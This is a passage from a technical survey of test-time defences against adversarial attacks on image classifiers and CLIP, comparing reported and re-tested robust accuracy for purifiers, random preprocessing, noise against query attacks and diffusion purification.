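The denoisers above run once per image, but the nine defences that Croce and colleagues timed run a new optimisation for each input. Seven alter the image, and the other two alter the model's internal activations. In the table, "base alone" is the classifier's accuracy under attack without the defence, and "cost" is running time as a multiple of that classifier's. All figures are for CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, except those for closed-loop control, which use 2/255.

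| Defence | Alters | Base already robust? | Reported | Re-tested | Base alone | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge Defense | Input | Yes | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Anti-Adversary | Input | Yes | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| AID-Purifier | Input | Yes | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Natural supervision | Input | Yes | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| SODEF | Model | Yes | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
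| Online purification | Input | No | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| ATLD+ | Input | No | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Score-based purification | Input | No | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
| Closed-loop control | Model | No | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |

(The 34.5% comes from Croce's own rerun of the original test, in which the designers had reported 50%.)

None of the five robust classifiers improved. The four weak ones did, but only the one with score-based purification improved much, and its 33.7% is well below what adversarial training achieves without the extra running time. ATLD+ is a borderline case because its classifier had gone through a form of adversarial training and looked strong until a better attack reduced its accuracy to 7.7%.

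Some layers, such as Anti-Adversary, cannot help even in principle. Anti-Adversary changes the image to make the classifier more confident in the label it already favours. If an attacker has made the classifier label a cat as a dog, the layer increases its confidence in "dog". The label stays the same apart from rare numerical errors, so the stack misclassifies the same inputs as the classifier alone. The layer also flattens the loss, which weakens attacks that rely on confidence scores and explains the reported 79.2% accuracy under attack. Under a strong attack transferred from the base model, accuracy was 63.7% with or without the layer.

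Hedge Defense had a more plausible rationale. It takes 20 gradient steps that raise the classifier's loss summed over all classes, on the theory that a wrong answer will collapse under this pressure sooner than a right one. Croce and colleagues tried it on three robust classifiers. Each pair of attacks below uses the same 1,000 images:

| Robust accuracy alone | With Hedge Defense, attack on the classifier only | With Hedge Defense, strongest attack found |
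|---|---|---|
| 63.0% | 65.9% | 61.0% |
| 59.2% | 65.5% | 59.2% |
| 45.0% | 54.1% | 45.2% |

The layer appears to add between 3 and 9 points against an attacker who ignores it, with the largest gain for the weakest model. The gain disappears when the attacker uses BPDA and EoT on a version of the defence with fewer steps.

AID-Purifier is the clearest case of a purifier doing harm. It uses a second network, trained to tell attacked images from clean ones, and adjusts each input until that network classifies it as clean. Under a direct attack on both the purifier and the classifier, adding the purifier lowered accuracy by 5.5 points on CIFAR-10 and from 23.3% to 18.2% on CIFAR-100. When the attack targeted the classifier alone, the purifier appeared to raise CIFAR-10 accuracy by 6.7 points.

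On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, AID-Purifier appeared to help, raising robust accuracy from 10.5% to 29.1% at a perturbation budget of 12/255. A longer attack reduced this to 25.0%, still a gain. But the base model was unusually weak. Croce and colleagues trained a classifier with over 40% robust accuracy on the same data by ordinary adversarial training, so retraining the base model would have helped more than adding the purifier.

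The other losses in the table are too small to say much about, since a two-point difference on 1,000 images is only 20 images. For the natural-supervision defence, Croce and colleagues also had to process 50 images at a time instead of 512 to fit their hardware, which may have weakened the defence. The finding that none of these layers improved a robust classifier is reliable, but it is less certain whether most of them do slight harm.

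Croce and colleagues do not think their findings rule out the whole approach. A defence that takes a lot of computation to run could still be worthwhile if attacking it takes much more. *Test-Time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost* (Yeh, Yu and Lu, 2025) pursues this idea with a purifier meant to plug into existing models. The purifier is designed to push the image past its original position, further from the boundary with other classes, and extra purification paths increase the computation needed for a full attack.

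Training an existing purifier, DISCO, in this way with one extra step raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.00% to 88.79% under an attack that did not account for the purifier. Under BPDA, with a different classifier behind it, accuracy rose from 47.37% to 56.34%. These results compare one purifier with another, so they don't show whether the owner of a robust classifier should install either. A defence that relies on attacks being expensive to compute also weakens as computing gets cheaper.

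### Robust versions of CLIP

Much of the recent work on test-time defences concerns CLIP, a model that matches images with text. To classify a photograph, CLIP turns it into a list of numbers called an embedding, does the same for phrases such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the phrase whose embedding points in the most similar direction. Ordinary CLIP has almost no resistance to attack, so researchers have made robust versions by continuing its training on attacked images. The best known are TeCoA and PMG-AFT, which use labelled images, and FARE, which doesn't need labels.

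Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, proposed a defence called test-time counterattacks (TTC). They had found that a little random noise moves the embedding of an attacked image less than that of a clean one, as if the attack had trapped the image. TTC adds noise to each input and measures how far the embedding moves. If it moves by less than a set fraction, TTC takes a few PGD steps to push the embedding as far as possible from where it was, changing no pixel value by more than 4/255. The model's weights stay the same.

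Xing and colleagues placed TTC in front of ordinary CLIP and the three robust versions, and averaged the results over 16 datasets. The attack took ten PGD steps with a budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget, and ignored TTC:

| Model | Under attack, alone | Under attack, with TTC | Gain in points | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 2.70% | 39.17% | +36.47 | −1.76 |
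| FARE | 20.00% | 33.85% | +13.85 | −1.10 |
| TeCoA | 26.54% | 29.06% | +2.52 | −0.44 |
| PMG-AFT | 28.76% | 30.81% | +2.05 | −0.41 |

Even in this favourable test, the gain shrinks as the base model gets more robust. Xing and colleagues explain that adversarial fine-tuning makes the encoder much less sensitive to small pixel changes, and that TTC needs this sensitivity to find a useful counterattack. If so, the two defences conflict, because the low sensitivity that makes the model robust also stops TTC from working.

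The large gain for FARE may partly reflect a weak baseline. *FPT-Noise* (2025) repeated the comparison with the same attack length and budget, also over 16 datasets, but its FARE model scored 29.07% without any layer. Adding TTC raised this to 32.85%, a gain of 3.78 points instead of 13.85. FARE with TTC scored within a point of the same result in both papers, so the main difference was how robust the model was without TTC. The new defence in *FPT-Noise* raised FARE further, to 35.41%, but added only 2.94 points to TeCoA.

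All these gains depend on the attacker not knowing about the layer. Xing and colleagues state that their attacker has the model's weights and gradients but does not know what the user does to the image. Comparing the rows of their table is therefore misleading. Ordinary CLIP with TTC scores 39.17% under attack, higher than every robust model, but that attack does not account for TTC, whereas the attack on TeCoA alone covers the whole system. Clean accuracy better supports their advice to use adversarial fine-tuning sparingly, since ordinary CLIP with TTC scores 59.75% and TeCoA only 40.25%.

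Later work has kept the same test. In *ReACT-CLIP*, Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026) list TTC and four other defences tested with attacks made against undefended CLIP, and they test their own defence the same way. They argue that this is realistic because an attacker can download the public model but may not know what a particular user has put in front of it. This is a reasonable description of some attackers, but the protection then depends on secrecy and may vanish when someone publishes the defence or discovers it.

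Oblivious tests of this kind also produce scores that can't be worst-case robust accuracy. Under a 100-step attack, ReACT-CLIP scored 58.99% at a budget of 1/255 and 64.25% at 16/255. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, because an attacker with the larger budget can always use the smaller perturbation. *ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) tests a defence that corrects CLIP's embedding directly. On CIFAR-10, it classified 79.39% of clean images correctly and 91.80% of attacked ones, so the attacker would have done better to leave the images unchanged. Su and Balogh attribute this to a flaw in attacks that push an image away from its true class without aiming at another. They also report some robustness against adaptive attacks, which is the more relevant finding.

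Scores for the same defence also vary widely. For TTC in front of ordinary CLIP at a budget of 4/255, Xing and colleagues report 20.63% under ten attack steps. With 100 steps, *TTP* (2025) reports an average of 6.8%, and Malik and colleagues report 31.33%. The choice of datasets probably explains part of the spread, but when measurements of one defence differ by more than twenty points, a gain of two or three points on a robust model means little.

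Xing and colleagues name Hedge Defense as the method most similar to TTC. It also changes each image by gradient steps at test time, and its designers reported gains of 2 to 4 points on robust classifiers against attacks that ignored the layer. Croce's adaptive attack eliminated those gains. TTC's gains of 2.5 points on TeCoA and 2.1 on PMG-AFT were also measured against attacks that ignored the layer.

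Xing and colleagues describe how an attacker could respond. Writing e for the image encoder, the attacker replaces the whole counterattack with a single gradient step from a random starting noise δ⁰:

$$p(x) \approx x + \delta^0 + \eta\,\nabla_\delta \big\|e(x+\delta)-e(x)\big\|\,\Big|_{\delta=\delta^0}$$

Here η is the step size. The attacker then runs ordinary PGD on the classification loss of this approximate stack. Xing and colleagues say this may break TTC but give no results.

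Encoders fine-tuned for robustness barely react to small noise, so Xing and colleagues kept the original, non-robust CLIP encoder to select the images that need a counterattack. That encoder might be an easier target, and an attacker could try to keep it from triggering the counterattack while using the rest of the perturbation against the robust encoder.

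## Random preprocessing with adversarial training

Random preprocessing makes a new random choice for each input, such as how far to rotate the image or which noise to add. Its designers hope that attackers cannot fit a perturbation to a choice the system has not yet made, and that probing the system will give them unreliable answers. Better attacks have removed most of the reported protection against attackers with full access to the model, although one 2026 result with adversarial training has partly held up so far. Adding noise to a robust model that has already been trained has brought large gains against attackers who can only send queries, at least when queries are limited.

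### Many random defences are not very random

The attacks that broke the random defences of 2018 used EoT with many draws per step. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) tested whether the many draws were necessary by repeating published attacks on five random defences with one draw per step. The original attack on Xie's random resizing took 1,000 steps with 30 draws each, or 30,000 gradient computations, and fooled the classifier on every image. Gao and colleagues also fooled it on every image, using 200 computations. Against Guo's transformations, they used 1,000 computations instead of 30,000 and succeeded 99.0% of the time.

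An attack with many small steps uses many different random draws, so it already averages over them to some extent. Extra averaging within each step helps only if the randomness is strong. Gao and colleagues tested this with heavy Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. With 1,000 gradient computations, the attack produced its chosen label for 34.8% of images using one draw per step, and 40.3% using ten draws per step and a tenth as many steps.

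### Why retraining can remove the protection

Strong randomness also confuses the classifier on clean images, so designers usually retrain it on transformed ones. Gao and colleagues argue that this retraining takes the protection away again. Write t_θ for the transform, where θ is the random choice. They call a classifier F invariant to the transform if

$$F(t_\theta(x)) = F(x) \quad \text{for every } \theta \text{ and } x$$

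If this holds, the transform never changes an answer, and every perturbation that fools F alone also fools the stack.

They illustrate the argument with a problem that can be solved exactly. Each input is a number drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean equal to its class label, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The best classifier predicts the sign of the number. The attacker may shift the number by up to ε, and the defence adds a random number θ with mean 1 and standard deviation σ.

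Gao and colleagues measure robustness as the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correct under attack. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution and s = √(1+σ²), this share is, in turn, for the undefended classifier, the defended one and the defended one after retraining:

$$\frac{\Phi(1-\varepsilon)}{\Phi(1)}, \qquad \frac{\Phi(-\varepsilon/s)+\Phi((2-\varepsilon)/s)}{\Phi(0)+\Phi(2/s)}, \qquad \frac{\Phi((1-\varepsilon)/s)}{\Phi(1/s)}$$

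Setting ε = 0.5 and σ = 1 gives these values:

| Classifier | Correct without attack | Share of those still correct under attack | Correct under attack, out of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random shift added | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Retrained on shifted inputs | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Retrained, majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

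The random shift moves the average input of class −1 to zero, on the decision boundary, so the classifier gets half of that class wrong. The inputs it still gets right are harder to flip on average, which makes it look more robust. Retraining moves the boundary to 1 and recovers some accuracy. A majority vote cancels the remaining noise, which restores the original classifier and its vulnerability to attack.

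The last column uses the more common measure, which counts all inputs. By that measure, the random shift never helps, and it lowers accuracy under attack by 8 points before retraining.

Gao and colleagues prove that in this setting protection strictly decreases as the classifier becomes more invariant. They found the same pattern on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using random combinations of up to six image transformations. Fine-tuning the classifier on transformed images raised clean accuracy above 90% and the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.3 or more, forcing the classifier to output a chosen label was almost impossible before fine-tuning and much easier afterwards.

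Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, but Gao and colleagues consider it fundamentally different because its robustness doesn't come from introducing errors. If they are right, a team that retrains a model to tolerate a random layer should not expect that layer to add much against a white-box attacker. But the proof covers only the simple problem above, and their definition of invariance includes attacked inputs. A transform that changed the classifier's predictions only on attacked inputs could avoid the trade-off, and Gao and colleagues suggest looking for one.

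### The Barrage of Random Transforms

In *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, Raff et al. (2019) combined dozens of transformations, including noise, blurring, colour changes and JPEG compression, and applied a random selection of them to each image in random order. They reported up to 24 times the accuracy of earlier work, even after accounting for obfuscated gradients.

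They had tested the defence, known as BaRT, with a form of BPDA in which a small neural network learns to imitate each transform and supplies its gradient. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt BaRT and compared this attack with simpler ones. These are accuracies on Imagenette with a budget of 16/255:

| Gradient used by the attacker | Full BaRT | Only the differentiable transforms |
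|---|---|---|
| Imitation networks | 52.32% | 65.28% |
| Identity | 36.49% | 41.25% |
| Exact wherever possible | 25.24% | 26.06% |

The attack did worse with the imitation networks than when it treated the transforms as doing nothing. Sitawarin and colleagues offer several explanations. Each output pixel of an imitation network depends only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, but cropping a 224-pixel image can move its content much further. The networks were also trained on untransformed images, whereas in the attack most of them received images that other transforms had already changed. And because the attack multiplies the gradients of several transforms together, one bad imitation can spoil the result.

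Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the best possible defence of this type, using 33 differentiable transforms and an automated search to tune their strengths and probabilities. Ordinary EoT with PGD lowered the defence's Imagenette accuracy only from 89.04% to 70.79%, but their own stronger attack lowered it to 6.34%.

They improved the attack by making its gradients less noisy and using an optimiser that is less sensitive to noise. Their attack averages the classifier's raw class scores over the draws, whereas standard EoT averages the loss, and then maximises the gap between the highest wrong score and the correct one. It also halves the gradient that flows through certain blocks of the network, a technique from research on transfer attacks, and combines several momentum terms so that each step draws on the directions of earlier ones. All three changes mattered, and with the first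 two but no momentum, accuracy fell only to 51%. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) also reports that momentum combined with averaging beats standard attacks on BaRT.

AutoAttack did badly here, even with ten draws per step. It left 85.46% accuracy on Imagenette and 61.13% on CIFAR-10, while the new attack left 29.91% on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack usually stops as soon as the model makes a mistake, which is a handicap against a random defence because one unlucky draw may have caused that mistake. An attacker does better by continuing to raise the average loss.

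### Training against attacks on random transforms

Since all the transforms in the tuned defence were differentiable, Sitawarin and colleagues could also train it adversarially, using 50 steps of their attack for each batch. The comparison below includes TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that explicitly balances clean accuracy against robustness:

| Model | Imagenette, clean | Imagenette, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
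|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's adversarial training | 78.25% | 37.10% | 81.90% | 45.30% |
| TRADES | 87.43% | 33.19% | 81.26% | 46.89% |
| Random transforms | 89.04% | 6.34% | 81.12% | 29.91% |
| Random transforms with adversarial training | 88.83% | 8.68% | 80.69% | 41.30% |

On both datasets the combination was less robust than adversarial training alone. Sitawarin and colleagues attribute this to the training attack. Their attack needs more than a thousand steps before accuracy stops falling, so the 50 steps used in training produce weak examples, and the model learns to resist only those. A longer training attack might fix this, but they lacked the resources to try it. In this kind of combination, randomness therefore makes attacks harder to compute for the defender during training as well as for the attacker.

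Yao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Model Robustness with Transformation-Invariant Attacks*, avoided this drawback by removing the randomness. Their classifier averages its predictions over eight fixed crops of each CIFAR-10 image, and the training attack targets all eight crops at once. Under a seven-step PGD attack, accuracy was 54.4%, compared with 49.7% for ordinary adversarial training. A single crop scored between 52.6% and 54.1%, so most of the gain seems to come from the changed weights rather than from averaging at test time. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, training on attacks against one crop at a time brought almost no improvement. These PGD attacks were short by current standards, and with 20 steps the CIFAR-10 accuracy fell to 50.3%.

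### Noise and a bilateral filter

*A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest recent claim that layers can reinforce each other. Its preprocessor adds Gaussian noise to every pixel and then smooths the image repeatedly with a bilateral filter. This filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, giving more weight to those that are close and similar in colour, so it removes noise without blurring sharp edges. The noise has a variance of 0.032, or a standard deviation of about 46 on the 0-to-255 scale, which is nearly six times the usual attack budget.

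Stalder and colleagues argue that noise and filtering stop different kinds of attack. The altered images that fool the classifier can be pictured as a region around the original image. An ideal filter pulls every altered image back towards the original, so it defeats attacks that succeed only near the largest change allowed. It can fail if a thin filament of the region reaches close to the original. Noise works well against thin filaments, because a random push easily knocks an image out of one, but it works badly against a thick ball. An attack that beats both defences needs a thick region close to the original, which takes up more of the available volume. The theory assumes a filter that leaves clean images unchanged, which Stalder and colleagues admit no real filter does, and it cannot establish what shape these regions have in a trained network.

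On a CIFAR-10 network without adversarial training, under an attack that used EoT, the filter alone raised accuracy from 0.2% to 1.2%, the noise alone raised it to 12.0%, and the two together raised it to 18.9%. The combined gain of 18.7 points was larger than the sum of the separate gains, 12.8 points, which Stalder and colleagues call "supralinear" robustness. A better-tuned version reached 30.8%, still below the 40.3% of a form of adversarial training that takes less computation than usual.

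They then trained larger networks adversarially, with the preprocessor in place. In the table, WRN-28-4 is a wide residual network with 28 layers and a width factor of 4, and "passes" is the number of times the filter runs during training and then in use:

| Network | Passes | Alone, AutoAttack | With preprocessor, AutoAttack | With preprocessor, EoT AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-4 | 10/50 | 58.28% | 67.24% | 62.36% |
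| WRN-28-10 | 10/50 | 61.60% | 68.56% | 63.68% |
| WRN-28-10 | 20/80 | 61.60% | 69.60% | 67.2% |
| WRN-28-10, longer training | 20/80 | 64.40% | 73.08% | 70.9% |
| WRN-82-12 | 20/100 | 71.41% | 74.32% | 73.00% |

The networks without a preprocessor are deterministic, so their standard AutoAttack scores are the right baseline for both columns. The gains are mostly 7 to 9 points under standard AutoAttack and range from 1.6 to 6.5 points under the EoT version. Averaging over the noise removed more than half of the gain for WRN-28-4 and nearly half for WRN-82-12.

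Stalder's claim to beat the previous best model also depends on the weaker test, standard AutoAttack. Stalder's largest model scores 74.32% on that test, above the 73.71% of Bartoldson's leading model, but only 73.00% under the EoT version. It is about half the size of the leading model and took roughly 35% of the computation to train, which is an achievement if the score holds. Its clean accuracy was 90.12%, against 93.04% for Bartoldson's WRN-82-12, although that network trained on three times as many synthetic images.

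Even the accuracies measured with EoT may be too high. On Sitawarin's CIFAR-10 defence, accuracy under AutoAttack with averaging was twice that under the best attack. Stalder and colleagues also used a PGD attack with EoT, but it averaged only two draws per step. *Stochastic Security* (2020), a paper on another random purifier, gives 10 to 30 as typical.

They designed a custom attack, TABPDA, for their preprocessor. It leaves out the noise and computes gradients on images passed only through the bilateral filter. They reason that the noise averages to zero, so the filtered image should equal the preprocessor's average output. This would be exact for a linear filter, but the bilateral filter isn't linear, so the average of many filtered noisy images can differ from the filtered clean image. TABPDA also ran for at most ten steps and does not seem to be a strong attack in general. In a separate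 test on a network with no preprocessor, it reduced accuracy to 16.1%, while a standard attack reduced it to 10.9%.

At the standard budget, the preprocessor still raised accuracy by at least 5.5 points under every attack in this group, including TABPDA. At larger budgets, the gains were larger under the other attacks but not under TABPDA. Stalder and colleagues suggest that gradient masking by the bilateral filter explains the extra gains, and they take the improvement that remains under TABPDA as evidence of real robustness. They also say that masking weakens the PGD attack used in training, and they propose training on TABPDA instead.

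The supralinear effect did not appear on Imagenet10, another ten-class subset of ImageNet. An ordinary network scored 11.5% under the EoT attack. It scored 28.1% with the filter, 36.1% with noise, and 37.1% with noise followed by the filter. If the separate gains had added up, the combination would have scored 52.7%. Stalder and colleagues suspect that each layer alone captures most of the available gain. They also see smaller improvements on larger adversarially trained networks, and suggest that such networks may learn similar transformations on their own, in which case the preprocessor would mainly speed up training.

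Every network tested with a preprocessor was also trained with one, so the results compare two ways of training. They don't show that adding this preprocessor to an already robust classifier would help.

### Why noise disturbs attackers who send queries

Without access to gradients, an attacker can estimate them from the system's scores. Let f(x) be the margin by which the correct class beats the best wrong one, so the attack succeeds when f falls below zero. The attacker sends x, then sends x plus a small random probe μu, and compares the two scores:

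$$g = \frac{f(x+\mu u)-f(x)}{\mu}\,u$$

Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, point out that this assumes each score belongs exactly to the image sent. If the system adds fresh noise of size ν to every query, the attacker instead measures

$$g = \frac{f(x+\mu u+\nu v_1)-f(x+\nu v_2)}{\mu}\,u$$

where v₁ and v₂ are separate random draws. If f is roughly linear nearby, the difference caused by the noise is typically √2·ν/μ times as large as the one caused by the probe. With ν = 0.02 and μ = 0.001, the noise is about 28 times stronger than the signal. The attacker can repeat each pair of queries and average, but would need about 800 repetitions just to make the two equal.

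An attacker can counter the noise with fewer queries by using a larger probe. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, found that one gradient-estimation attack, NES, almost never failed against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network when the noise scale ν and the probe size μ were both 0.01. They say that earlier work, including Byun's, overestimated the protection from small noise because it ignored larger probes. However, a probe that is too large estimates the slope at x less accurately. Raising μ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of NES on ImageNet from 5.1% to 22.8%.

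Qin and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the number of queries that such an attack needs. The bound grows with the square of ν/μ + 0.71. It describes how far noise weakens the attacker's guarantee of success but does not rule out faster attacks.

### Noise in front of a finished robust model

Qin and colleagues added noise to adversarially trained models that others had already released, without any retraining. This is a direct test of whether an input layer adds protection to a robust model, though only against query attacks. Each attack could send up to 10,000 queries with a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. Qin and colleagues tuned the probe size and the number of repeated queries (1, 5 or 10) separately for each attack. The table shows how often attacks on CIFAR-10 failed, so higher is better for the defender:

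| Defence | Clean accuracy | NES | Bandit | SignHunter | Square | ECO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.60% | 1% | 3% | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| Noise, ν = 0.02 | 93.60% | 5% | 47.8% | 22.6% | 11.6% | 68.8% |
| Adversarial training | 89.48% | 80.7% | 62.3% | 47.6% | 49.9% | 48.4% |
| Both, ν = 0.05 | 87.40% | 84.2% | 89.1% | 73.7% | 73.0% | 91.1% |

An attacker who picked the best of these five methods would fail 47.6% of the time against adversarial training alone and 73.0% of the time against the combination. On ImageNet, the lowest failure rate rose from 15.9% to 38.6%, and clean accuracy dropped from 61.60% to 58.15%.

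The combination works partly because adversarially trained models tolerate noise well. The robust CIFAR-10 model lost 2.1 points of clean accuracy at ν = 0.05, whereas the ordinary model lost 3.0 points at less than half that noise level. Gao's argument suggests that the same tolerance would mean that noise does little to stop a white-box attacker.

Gao and colleagues accept that randomness can slow attackers who can make only a few queries. In *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, a plain-language account of their work, they say they found no evidence that random preprocessing works against white-box attackers. They also note that a black-box attacker may be able to work out which transforms a system uses and compute the averages on a local copy.

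Averaging repeated queries can also remove much of the benefit. Qin and colleagues tested noise without adversarial training against Square, an attack that tries random square-shaped changes. On CIFAR-10, Square failed 30.1% of the time with one query per measurement and 12.1% of the time with ten, within the same total of 10,000 queries. They describe the effect of averaging as limited, which is much more accurate for NES than for Square.

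### The 2017 competition

Xie's defence faced still weaker attackers in the NIPS 2017 competition. The organisers ran each defence on images that the competing attacks had already produced, so no attack could adapt to a particular defence by querying it. Xie's entry came second out of 107 against 156 attacks, while its adversarially trained model without the random layers came 56th. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the competition report, confirms the second place. The entry also averaged its predictions over 30 random patterns per image and sometimes flipped the image, so resizing and padding may not explain the whole difference.

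In their own tests, Xie and colleagues gave the attacker increasing knowledge of the random layers. The attacker targeted the bare network, the network with one fixed resizing pattern, or an ensemble of 21 patterns. The table shows accuracy under the strongest iterative attack they used, known as C&W after Carlini and Wagner:

| Network behind the random layers | Bare network attacked | One pattern | 21 patterns |
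|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (Inception-v3) | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |
| Adversarially trained | 98.8% | 99.1% | 86.1% |

Accuracy fell sharply once the attacker took several patterns into account. C&W searches for the smallest change that fools the network, so its images tend to lie just across the decision boundary, where a slight resizing can move them back. PGD uses the whole perturbation budget, and its images usually end up further across, which may be why Gao and colleagues needed only 200 steps to defeat the random resizing completely.

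*GenAttack* (2018) tested the kind of adversarial training that Xie had used, in which the model learns from attacks made against several networks. This training had done well in the competition against adversarial images made in advance, but it was much less robust against GenAttack's query attack, which evolves a population of candidate images without using gradients. The attack also defeated one of Guo's random transformations by averaging the results of 32 queries to score each candidate.

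### Attacks built for noisy answers

All seven query attacks in Qin's main tests use the system's scores and were designed for deterministic models. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) designed PopSkipJump, an attack on random classifiers that needs only the predicted label. It adapts HopSkipJump, an efficient attack on deterministic systems, by adjusting the number of queries to the amount of noise, so that it repeats queries only as often as necessary. They tested it on several existing random defences and found that these added almost no robustness against label-only attacks. This makes Qin's gains look less reliable, since an attacker can choose the method that works best under noise.

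Randomness can help an attacker who needs to succeed only once. If an altered image fools the system on 5% of draws, sending it 20 times gives a 64% chance of at least one success. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) concludes that randomness can make a defence more vulnerable to repeated attempts and is often unnecessary for its robustness. It recommends testing a deterministic version of any random defence as well.

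A system can prevent attacks from succeeding through a lucky random draw by voting over many randomly altered copies of each image. But Qin and colleagues point out that voting gives a querying attacker more accurate gradient estimates and multiplies the computation needed for every prediction. They therefore add noise only once per query, which keeps the answers unreliable for attackers but leaves the system open to repeated attempts.

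## Purification with diffusion models

A diffusion purifier adds noise to an image, then uses a neural network to remove it before passing the image to the classifier. A layer that only adds noise passes on the noisy image. Early tests suggested that purification would protect both ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers. Under better attacks, it has reduced the robustness of adversarially trained classifiers or, at best, left it unchanged.

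### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model trains on clean images mixed with known amounts of noise and learns to estimate a slightly cleaner version at each noise level. Time t runs from 0, the original image, to 1, pure noise. DiffPure jumps straight to a chosen time t:

$$x(t) = \sqrt{\alpha(t)}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t)}\;\epsilon$$

Here x_a is the incoming image, ε (in this formula only) is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and α(t) falls from 1 towards 0 as t grows. The denoiser then works back to time 0 in small steps, each removing some of the estimated noise and adding a little fresh noise. The classifier labels the result.

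For CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues chose t = 0.1, which takes 100 denoising steps. With the usual noise schedule, α(0.1) is about 0.90, so the image keeps 95% of its contrast and the noise has a standard deviation of about 41 on the 0-to-255 scale, five times the attacker's budget of 8.

If t is too small, much of the perturbation survives. If it is too large, the denoiser has to invent parts of the picture and may draw a different object. Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images move closer together as t grows. They also bound the distance between the purified image x̂ and the clean image x:

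$$\|\hat{x}-x\| \le \|\delta\| + C_1\sqrt{e^{2\gamma(t)}-1} + C_2\,\gamma(t)$$

C₁ and C₂ are constants, and γ(t) grows with t. At t = 0 the bound equals the size of the attacker's perturbation δ, and it rises with t. It therefore describes the damage done by noise but gives no reason to expect purification to bring an attacked image closer to the original. For a CIFAR-10 image at t = 0.1, the middle term alone is about eight times the largest perturbation the budget allows.

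Designers choose t by experiment. When Nie and colleagues raised t from 0.075 to 0.1, accuracy under a BPDA attack rose from 77.43% to 81.40% and clean accuracy fell from 91.03% to 89.02%. Lee and Kim used a stronger attack and found that robust accuracy rose until about t = 0.2 and then declined, while clean accuracy fell throughout.

GDMP, another diffusion purifier, tries to avoid this trade-off by pulling the image back towards the input during denoising. Lee and Kim tested it on CIFAR-10 with and without this guidance, using two measures of similarity:

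| Guidance | Clean accuracy | Identity BPDA | PGD with gradients through the purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Mean squared error | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| Structural similarity | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

Both kinds of guidance improved clean accuracy but lowered robustness, presumably because staying close to an attacked image also preserves the attack. Guidance with mean squared error reduced robustness by more than a third, and guidance with structural similarity reduced it by more than four fifths. Evaluation with BPDA showed almost none of this loss.

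### How the measured protection shrank

DiffPure originally scored 70.64% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same size and without extra data. Nie and colleagues used AutoAttack with 20 random draws per step. To save memory, they computed gradients by the adjoint method, which solves a second differential equation backwards instead of storing every denoising step. In theory this gives the exact gradient, but numerical errors can make it inaccurate.

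Lee and Kim ran PGD for 200 steps, also with 20 draws. DiffPure kept 74.38% accuracy when they used adjoint gradients and 46.84% when they differentiated directly through a shortened purifier, so better gradients alone lowered accuracy by 27.5 points. The choice of attack also mattered, since AutoAttack with the better gradients left accuracy at 63.60%. *ADBM* (2024) separately measured 45.83% and found that more steps or draws did not help the attacker.

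These figures come from purifying each attacked image once, but purification is random, so the result can change from one run to the next. Wang and colleagues purified each image ten times and found that 46.3% of attacked images fooled the classifier on some tries but not others. An attacker who can resubmit an image needs only one success. On images that had not been attacked, the classifier's average accuracy was 90.98%, but it was right on all ten tries for only 76.56% of them.

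| Tested by | Attack on DiffPure | Counted as correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack on the classifier alone | One try | 89.58% |
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients, 20 draws | One try | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD, 200 steps, 20 draws, shortened purifier | One try | 46.84% |
| Wang and colleagues | Selective attack, 150 steps, 10 draws | Average of ten tries | 42.54% |
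| Wang and colleagues | Same | All ten tries right | 22.66% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, 100 steps, 10 draws, corrected gradients | All ten tries right | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Same | Majority of ten right | 39.45% |

The first three rows use a 28-layer classifier and the rest use a 70-layer one, so small differences between the two groups mean little. The majority vote is the fairest rule for a defender who has the resources to use it. It scores 39.45%, a little below the 44.04% that Mądry's 2017 network scores on RobustBench without a purifier.

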